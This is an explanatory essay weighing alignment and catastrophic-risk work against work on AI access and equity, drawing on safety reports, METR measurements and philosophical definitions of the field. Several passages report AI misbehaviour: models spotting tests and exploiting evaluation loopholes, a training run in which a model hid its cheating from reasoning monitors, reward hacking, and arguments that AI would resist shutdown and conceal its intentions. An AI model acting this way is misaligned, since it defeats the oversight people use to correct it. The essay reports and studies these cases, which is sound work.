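# Should AI safety researchers concentrate on alignment, or also work on access and equity?

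## What the disagreement is about and how it arose

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but people who work in it disagree about which harms it should cover. Some want the field to concentrate on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and on preventing catastrophe. Others want it to also address discrimination, inequality and some people's lack of access to useful AI. They disagree partly about what "AI safety" means and partly about where scarce researchers, money and attention should go.

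Suppose a machine-learning researcher has two job offers. In one job, she would test whether AI models follow their instructions, for example by setting tasks on which a model can score well by cheating and then checking whether it cheats. This work is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reported that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

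In the other job, she would improve AI for speakers of a language with little training data. In tests for *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the best models reached almost 99% accuracy in the languages with the most data, while every model family fell to between 60 and 69% in those with the least, where guessing would give 50%. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions and found scores 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) lists 2,191 languages with very low digital presence and seven dominant ones. *Structural Silence* (2026) explains why the gap is self-reinforcing. Developers gather training text from the web, so languages with more text get better models, which attract the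 users and investment that pay for further improvement.

Her daily work would depend on how much text exists in the language. *BYOL* (2026) describes giving a model extra training where there is some text and, where there is almost none, translating the user's question into a bigger language and the answer back. Simply adding languages to one model tends to lower its overall performance. Both jobs are technical work on language models, and one person could plausibly do either, so the choice between them is real.

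### The terms

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Testing whether models follow instructions is part of this work. The definition doesn't specify whose goals count, so a model that helps a swindler as intended is aligned with the swindler. Much alignment research ultimately aims to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of extinction or permanent ruin.

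The language job is about access, meaning whether people can use AI in practice. They may lack an internet connection, money, skills or permission, or the model may handle their language poorly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably under 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gap between the people or countries that can use and build AI and those that cannot is called the AI divide, and it is part of the older digital divide. Equity is the broader question of whether people and countries fairly share both the benefits and the burdens of AI. It can be poor even where access is excellent. For example, everyone in a city might have a good chatbot on their phone while the workers who screened its worst outputs suffer psychological harm.

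The narrow view of AI safety work includes only alignment and catastrophic risk, while the broad view also includes social harms such as discrimination and inequality.

### Four questions that people run together

An individual researcher has one career and must largely choose between alignment and work on access and equity. The right choice depends on her abilities, on who would take the job she turns down, and on how much good her time would have done in its best other use.

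A foundation with money for forty projects faces a different choice, because it can pay for both kinds of work and has to decide how much to give each. It will want to know how neglected each problem is, meaning how few people and how little money the problem has for its size. Its decision can change from year to year as other funders come and go.

A separate question is what the label "AI safety" should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus among those who use it. They argue that the question is more than terminological, because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and whom politicians consult as experts. For example, a government discussing AI safety may not consult a scholar of discrimination if nobody counts that scholar as a safety researcher.

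The disagreement also concerns what a government safety institute should do. Such a body has a legal mandate and a limited staff, and it works alongside other agencies. If a data-protection regulator already handles privacy, an institute can leave privacy to the regulator without implying that it is unimportant.

A person can give different answers to the four questions. The researcher could take the alignment job because she is unusually good at it, hope that foundations pay for more language work, think that "AI safety" should include discrimination, and still want a small state institute to spend its time on dangerous capabilities. Similarly, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led one narrow assessment of AI and one broad one, which is consistent because the two assessments have different purposes. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2025 edition addressed bias, privacy,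 copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. One stated reason was to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a wider brief. Bengio co-chaired that panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that he founded. The panel published its first report in July 2026, on what the United Nations (2026) described as the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

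The label "AI safety" is harder to divide in this way. In a foreword to the same report, whose scope had been narrowed, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and he called fair access to computing power and data essential.

### Three kinds of distributive concern

"Equity" also hides some differences. At least three concerns go under that name, and they call for different work.

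The most familiar concern is that an AI system, or the process of making it, harms particular groups by leaving some people worse off than they would otherwise have been. For example, a biased algorithm might deny a patient treatment, or a company might train an image generator on artists' work without asking them. Remedies include audits, liability, better data and sometimes not deploying the system.

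Missing out on AI's benefits is a different problem from being harmed by AI. A farmer whose language no model handles well lacks a benefit that others have. She needs more or better AI, whereas an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may need less of it.

Unequal control concerns who makes the decisions about AI. A few companies and states own the computing power, set the rules for the models and can withdraw them. Control can be very unequal even when everyone has access and nobody is discriminated against. For example, a country might have cheap, excellent AI in all its languages but depend completely on one foreign firm for it.

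Progress on one of these problems can set back another. Wider access to a biased system exposes more people to the bias, and free access from a dominant company may deepen dependence on it. The problems also overlap more than the examples suggest. Beibitkhan found that models writing in Kazakh and Mongolian stayed fluent, but their content became significantly less accurate. A user who acts on a well-phrased wrong answer about a medicine suffers a harm as well as missing a benefit.

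This distinction affects what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That covers discrimination, and they also list private concentration of power and resources. It is much less clear that it covers the farmer's case. If missing out is not a harm *from* an AI system, work on access falls outside even this definition, however valuable it is, unless it also prevents harms such as dangerous wrong answers or widening economic inequality. A person can therefore accept the broad definition and still deny that the language job is safety work.

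### How two research communities formed

The AI ethics research community studies discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, mostly systems already in use. AI ethics and AI safety both took firm shape from the mid-2010s (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, *Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). The safety community began with alignment and drew on the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described highly capable AI as a possible threat to human existence. The ethics community grew out of an older tradition of research on the social effects of algorithms, and it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm.

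*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set much of the early technical agenda for safety. The six researchers, then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

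- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for an office free of mess, it disables its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: nobody can check every item it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that a stray phone is not a sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
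- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues chose the robot deliberately, because they thought that accidents could be discussed productively without superintelligent machines and that extreme scenarios invited imprecise speculation. They also strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. This was an ordinary choice of scope for one paper, but the title included "AI safety", so readers could easily assume that the paper covered the whole field. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real deployments to look for what the existing framework did not adequately address.

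The ethics community's main conferences began in 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency first met on February 23 and 24 at New York University's law school. It grew out of workshops on machine learning, and the organisers expected over 450 people, according to ACM FAccT, as the conference is now called. The two prize-winning papers give a fair idea of its interests. One was a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair, and the other examined an algorithm that helped staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A sister conference on AI, ethics and society, AIES, began the same year.

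For some years the two communities mostly worked apart. Their disagreement became public in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In March an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories worried about losing control of civilisation to nonhuman minds, but also about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.

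Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the open letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and with its point about tech leaders. They objected to the rest as fearmongering about imagined digital minds, which they thought steered debate away from exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have.

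A one-sentence statement released on May 30 placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also address the harms people were already experiencing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied a day later that other AI risks were "as important" and "much more urgent", including people misusing AI long before any AI went rogue. In June the executive committee of ACM FAccT and more than 250 other signatories asked policymakers to use researchers' existing tools for designing, auditing and resisting AI systems.

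The texts of 2023 record a fierce dispute among some prominent people, but they are poor evidence of what the average member of the AI ethics or AI safety community believed. The quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson had joked in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other" like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), who places himself mostly on the safety side, thought the joke exaggerated but truer than one might wish. The lists of signatures suggest that it was exaggerated, since Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy all signed both the pause letter and the FAccT statement.

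The pause letter and the reply to it both deal with harm and control, but they hardly mention people who lack AI altogether, apart from the hope expressed in the letter for systems built "for the clear benefit of all".

### What each community studies today

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved by July 2025. Ethics researchers were largely alone in studying racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of ways to contest automated decisions. Topics studied mostly by safety researchers included catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, tampering with a system's reward signal, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reach their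 answers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference wholly its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew some of the safety papers from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A different selection might have somewhat changed which topics appeared to belong mainly to each field.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers share many interests. Both try to explain how models reach their outputs, criticize bad benchmarks, and look for ways to learn human values and build them into AI systems. But they often have different goals when they study the same subject. In governance, for example, ethics researchers mainly want to establish who is liable, while safety researchers are more concerned with making the system technically reliable.

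Häggström advises against the old labels of "near-term" ethics and "long-term" safety, because many experts now expect the critical advances within years. Bo and colleagues say that the safety field has widened, partly in response to its critics, to include governance and the study of whole systems in their social setting. The call for papers for the 2027 ACM FAccT conference lists value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, but it excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns", which some alignment researchers will read as a criticism of their work.

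Access does not appear by name in that list of topics. A smaller conference, ACM EAAMO, is devoted to equity and access in algorithms, mechanisms and optimization. Its *Call for Papers* announced the sixth edition for Munich in November 2026. A researcher who took the language job might well find her closest colleagues there, or among specialists in language technology, and have little to do with either side of the 2023 dispute.

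## The case for concentrating on alignment and catastrophic risk

People who want AI safety to concentrate on alignment and catastrophe seldom deny that AI causes other harms. In a 2023 remark that Häggström quotes, Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of much smarter machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that bias and discrimination also needed urgent action. Others who rank the problems this way give similar reasons. They argue that the harm could reach everyone and be irreversible, that time is short, that few people work on the problem, and that the necessary skills are rare. They also argue that a fair distribution of AI's benefits would be worth little to people who had lost control of AI.

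### Why the harm could be total and permanent

Häggström divides the basic case into a claim about what AI will be able to do and a claim about the goals it will have. On ability, he argues that people can build, perhaps soon, a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, so the brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. The machine wouldn't need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

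Häggström supports the claim about goals with two ideas from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine could be very intelligent and still be willing to kill people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. For example, a system that pursues a company's profits has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it earns nothing when it is off. It also has a reason to acquire resources, and to hide its intentions for as long as people could still stop it. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved this framework like a theorem, but he thinks it has survived more than a decade of criticism.

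Minor versions of the problem are easy to find. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Researchers also trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a stage in a video game. When they moved the coin, the model still went as far right as it could, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. These failures did little damage because people could switch the systems off or retrain them.

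Loss of control would remove that remedy. A hospital can withdraw a biased diagnostic tool and try to compensate the patients, but nobody could withdraw a system that had become able to stop them from doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and they think humanity would get no second try, so they call for an international halt to development. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, compared the public response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media play down a comet on course for Earth.

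The narrow view limits which harms safety researchers should focus on, but not which methods they should use to prevent them. Its supporters include people who do technical research and people who think research will come too late. Häggström noted in 2024 that much of the safety community had come to believe that solving alignment might not be enough and that AI progress might also have to slow down.

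### How much time there is

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

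The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

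Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will soon do all AI research, but it is less welcome for alignment, because designing good tests is a large part of alignment work and models are improving much faster at the tasks that make AI more capable.

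Häggström regards the ability to do AI research as especially important, because an AI that has it could produce better AI at a growing speed. Rapid progress is well established, but the evidence conflicts on whether it will become a self-sustaining acceleration. Newsroom America reported that, according to a METR study, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power might still hold it back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety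 & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it.

### Why its holders think alignment is unsolved

Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for aligning very capable AI. An accident at Google illustrates one of the difficulties. Developers supervise models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa) described a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning as well.

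The model then wrote about shortcuts much less but kept taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought that training was going well.

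The run was small and led to no Google product. Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The episode is therefore poor evidence that present models are plotting anything, but much better evidence that an obvious way of correcting bad behaviour can hide it instead, as people who worry about more capable systems have feared.

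### Few people and rare skills

The number of people working full time on catastrophic risk from AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that ranks this problem very highly. The same source describes safety jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, only a few of whom have the abilities employers want. Those few tend to receive several offers, so the gap between the best candidate and the next is often large, and some posts stay empty.

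If this is right, the researcher with two job offers can't assume that someone equally good will take the alignment job if she declines it. But the argument applies to any work that needs an unusual combination of skills, and a machine-learning researcher who speaks Kazakh is probably even harder to replace in the language job.

### Safety as a precondition of fair distribution

Those who hold the narrow view often add that equity depends on safety, because people can share AI's benefits fairly only if they survive and remain able to decide how to share them. Häggström describes the arrival of very capable AI as a fork in the road at which people must get safety right to enjoy the enormous benefits at all.

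Humans must keep control of AI for its benefits to be shared fairly, but this precondition alone is a weak reason to neglect fairness, unless one is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. Let *p* be the chance that humans keep control, *B* the value of the future if they do, and *F* the additional value of sharing its benefits fairly. If the future is worth nothing when humans lose control, its expected value is *p* × (*B* + *F*). If *p* is 90%, the risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of work that increases *F* by only a tenth.

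The argument is strong when a researcher can change *p*, the probability that we avoid catastrophe. If we do avoid it, the future's value is *B* + *F*, where *F* is the value of fairness and *B* is the value of everything else. Raising *p* by a small amount *d* is worth *d* × (*B* + *F*), because it makes all of that value slightly more likely. Raising *F* by some amount is worth *p* times that amount. Although safety has to come first, the choice still depends on how much one more researcher can change *p* and *F*.

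Many benefits of access also arrive before any catastrophe could. A patient who gets a correct answer in Mongolian about a medicine next year benefits regardless of what happens in 2040. Control of AI is also necessary for fairness but not sufficient, since an aligned AI could still serve only its owners.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

To compare how much one more person can do about different problems, many people on this side use a framework that the funder Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours developed. They want to know the good that one extra person would do. Nobody can measure that directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

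good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem solved. Solvability (or tractability) is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra person. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person, because the other quantities cancel.

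Suppose that solving a problem would do a million units of good, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it. If 1,000 people already work on the problem, one more person increases resources by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and does 100 units of good. If 100,000 people already work on it, one more person increases resources by only 0.001% and does one unit of good.

That hundredfold difference comes from an assumption about diminishing returns. The calculation held solvability fixed, meaning that a 1% increase in workers solves the same share of the problem however many people already work on it. Returns are then logarithmic, so going from 1,000 people to 2,000 achieves as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. 80,000 Hours thinks most problems behave roughly this way, because people take the best opportunities first. If each worker instead achieved the same amount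 however many others there were, a 1% increase would solve more of a crowded problem than of a neglected one. This would exactly offset the difference in neglectedness, so it wouldn't matter how neglected a problem was.

A field can also be neglected for good reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health, but very few institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the attempt would fail. Neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. Holders of the narrow view think future generations are neglected for this reason, but the same is true of people who speak languages in which companies can sell little software.

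80,000 Hours treats a difference of less than about a hundredfold between two problems' scores as fairly uncertain, and it doesn't believe the ten-thousandfold differences that sometimes result. It also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will usually beat a broad one. Comparing "alignment" with "inequality" is unfair for this reason. A fairer comparison would set alignment against a narrower problem, such as giving accurate medical answers in twenty named languages.

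Scale also depends heavily on values. 80,000 Hours measures it mainly by the effect on future generations, which favours work that might prevent extinction. This reflects longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. A reader who rejects longtermism may find the case weaker.

### The case without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley answer that most of it is left. They apply the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use to decide, for example, whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of one over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% for the next decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a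 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on alignment and AI governance. It would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI. They assume the whole package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefits to Americans can be calculated in four steps.

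| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on average | 0.055% lower risk of death × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value in dollars | × $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive | about 80% | $517 billion |

The $7 million is the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for a life. Agencies derive such values from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley chose this value and the discount rate to make their case harder to establish. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

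The calculation covers three dangers together, so it doesn't give a separate result for AI. As a rough guide, if lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion on reducing AI risk would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 65,000.

On a longtermist view, the loss from extinction includes the value of all the people who would never live. This makes extinction far worse than a catastrophe that a few million people survive, and it can justify paying for refuges from which survivors could rebuild, even though these would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley think that a government acting on this view would burden living people so heavily that voters would remove it. They also think the policy would achieve little extra, because the best protections already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each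 further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, if two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second a quarter.

Whether safety researchers should concentrate on catastrophic risk depends partly on which argument for preventing catastrophe one accepts. A committed longtermist will rank preventing extinction above almost any improvement in access. The ordinary cost-benefit argument implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe, but not that this is better than spending the money on access, because good projects of both kinds could pass a cost-benefit test.

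### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so every estimate of its probability rests on judgement. Ord's 10% estimate combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 5%. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording.

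They reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. In the $10 billion example, the argument can withstand a large overestimate of the risk, but not an unlimited one. On Ord's figure, the risk from AI over the next decade is about 1%, so the money would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the money would have to remove 1.5% of it. If it were a hundred times smaller, the money would have to remove 15%, and the case would start to look doubtful.

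This argument is more vulnerable to an error about whether safety work helps. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point reduction with little more than the thought that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the world could be, given what we know. That seems plausible for vaccines, but 80,000 Hours reports that some critics think the AI safety field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. If they were right, the work would do more harm if the risk were higher.

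Uncertainty about timing is no reason to relax either, because AI may progress faster than forecasters expect. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

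### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of the longtermists' reasoning but disputes their calculations. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a simple model in which each century humanity survives is worth *v* and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value is only 4*v*, or four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't last long.

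Now suppose people eliminate this century's risk but leave the later risks unchanged. The future becomes worth five centuries instead of four, a gain of one century. The gain would be the same if *r* were 1% or 50%. Those who think the danger is very high therefore can't also assume that averting it once would save an immense future. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that longtermists often ignore this background risk and neglect how populations actually grow and shrink.

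Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be safer, perhaps with the help of aligned AI. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a 20% risk now would be worth 200 centuries rather than one. The dispute then depends on that prediction, and Thorstad finds little evidence for it.

His criticism is a serious problem for people who base the case for the narrow view on the far future. It barely affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because most of the benefit they count goes to people already alive.

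### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that time is short. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI's effects to be large but gradual, since hospitals, courts and companies will be slow to hand important decisions to it. In their view, an AI's power also depends on what people let it do, so they put less trust in aligning models than in ordinary safeguards around them, such as limited permissions, monitoring and audits. They also want societies to become better at absorbing failures.

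If they are right, people will have time to learn from smaller accidents, and the case for concentrating on catastrophe now is weaker. METR's results don't refute them, because a time horizon measures what a model can do in a test. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told reporters in November that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The best reply to the argument about slow adoption is that AI companies get the most capable models first and can adopt them within days. Slow adoption in hospitals does little to delay a company that uses its own models to build the next ones, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. But much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would also protect against a misaligned system. Someone persuaded by them might leave alignment for work on monitoring and access controls, and would still be working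 on catastrophic risk.

### Alignment work as product development

Another worry is that alignment researchers mostly do unpaid or underpaid work for AI companies. A model that does what its users intend is a better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

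The framework can account for this objection. 80,000 Hours distinguishes people who work on a problem deliberately from those who help solve it while pursuing something else, such as profit. Where companies already do much of the useful work, an extra researcher will solve less of what remains, so solvability is lower. Some alignment jobs are therefore much less valuable than they would seem from a count of full-time safety researchers.

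Customers complain when a coding assistant ignores instructions, so companies will pay to fix that. They have less reason to pay for a test that might stop them from releasing a model, or for research on failures that customers can't see, like the unmentioned cheating in Google's training run. The researcher with two job offers would have to ask which kind of test she would run, who would see the results, and whether the company would have run the test without her.

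## The case for counting discrimination and inequality as safety problems

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include work on discrimination. Researchers can accept this and still rank catastrophe above other harms, just as doctors can agree that heart attacks are more urgent than eczema and still count dermatology as medicine.

They call their broad definition the Safety Conception. It includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked but often don't apply it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety is a small example. It defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks".

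### Two narrower definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the Safety Conception with two rivals. One, the Catastrophic Conception, holds that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems, which is roughly the narrow view.

The Engineering Conception defines AI safety by the methods of safety engineers, who look for ways a system can go wrong, estimate how likely each is, and recommend how to lower the overall risk. Research counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies these methods to AI. Testing whether a self-driving car's camera fails in fog would qualify, but Bostrom's argument that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal would not, nor would a proposal to license the largest models. The definition therefore excludes some of the main reasons for worrying about catastrophe, as well as much research on society.

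Safety engineers have a good reason to object when people equate safety with alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes what a system should achieve from what it must avoid. A delivery drone can bring every parcel on time, as its makers intended, and still hit people on the way. An AI system that does what its designers want can likewise be unsafe.

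Engineering can also include more social factors than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that harms from high-consequence systems have social as well as technical causes, so technical experts can't prevent them alone. After a plane crash, investigators may examine the crew's training and the airline's incentives as well as the wing. If safety engineering includes all this, the Engineering Conception covers much research on discrimination, though still not Bostrom's philosophy.

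### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what the term "AI safety" should mean rather than what it already means, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition that explains why the research everyone counts as AI safety belongs to one field, and that helps reduce the harms AI causes.

Supporters of a broader definition of AI safety point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that many of the methods work for large and small harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained similar material. Some catastrophic scenarios, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that ethics researchers already study. Defining safety as only the prevention of catastrophe would split this work arbitrarily.

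The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) partly supports this case. It examined 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which have little to do with extinction. But the search terms included "robust", which favours such papers, and the review left out the online forums where people discuss catastrophe most. All eight of its risk categories, which include adversarial attacks and unsafe exploration, are ways a system can malfunction. The review is good evidence that AI safety research is broader than existential risk, but weaker evidence that it already includes inequality.

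To decide which definition would reduce harm best, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm from AI each would probably prevent, and politicians consult experts on the same basis.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count in the ranking.
- In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but projects must use engineering methods.

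They expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because each of the others would automatically exclude some good projects and knowledgeable people. They also worry about gatekeeping. In the Catastrophic Scenario, an experiment on a current model counts as safety research only if its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the team already thinking about catastrophe would bother to make that connection. Companies might also exploit the narrow definition by talking about distant dangers while resisting regulation of the products they sell now.

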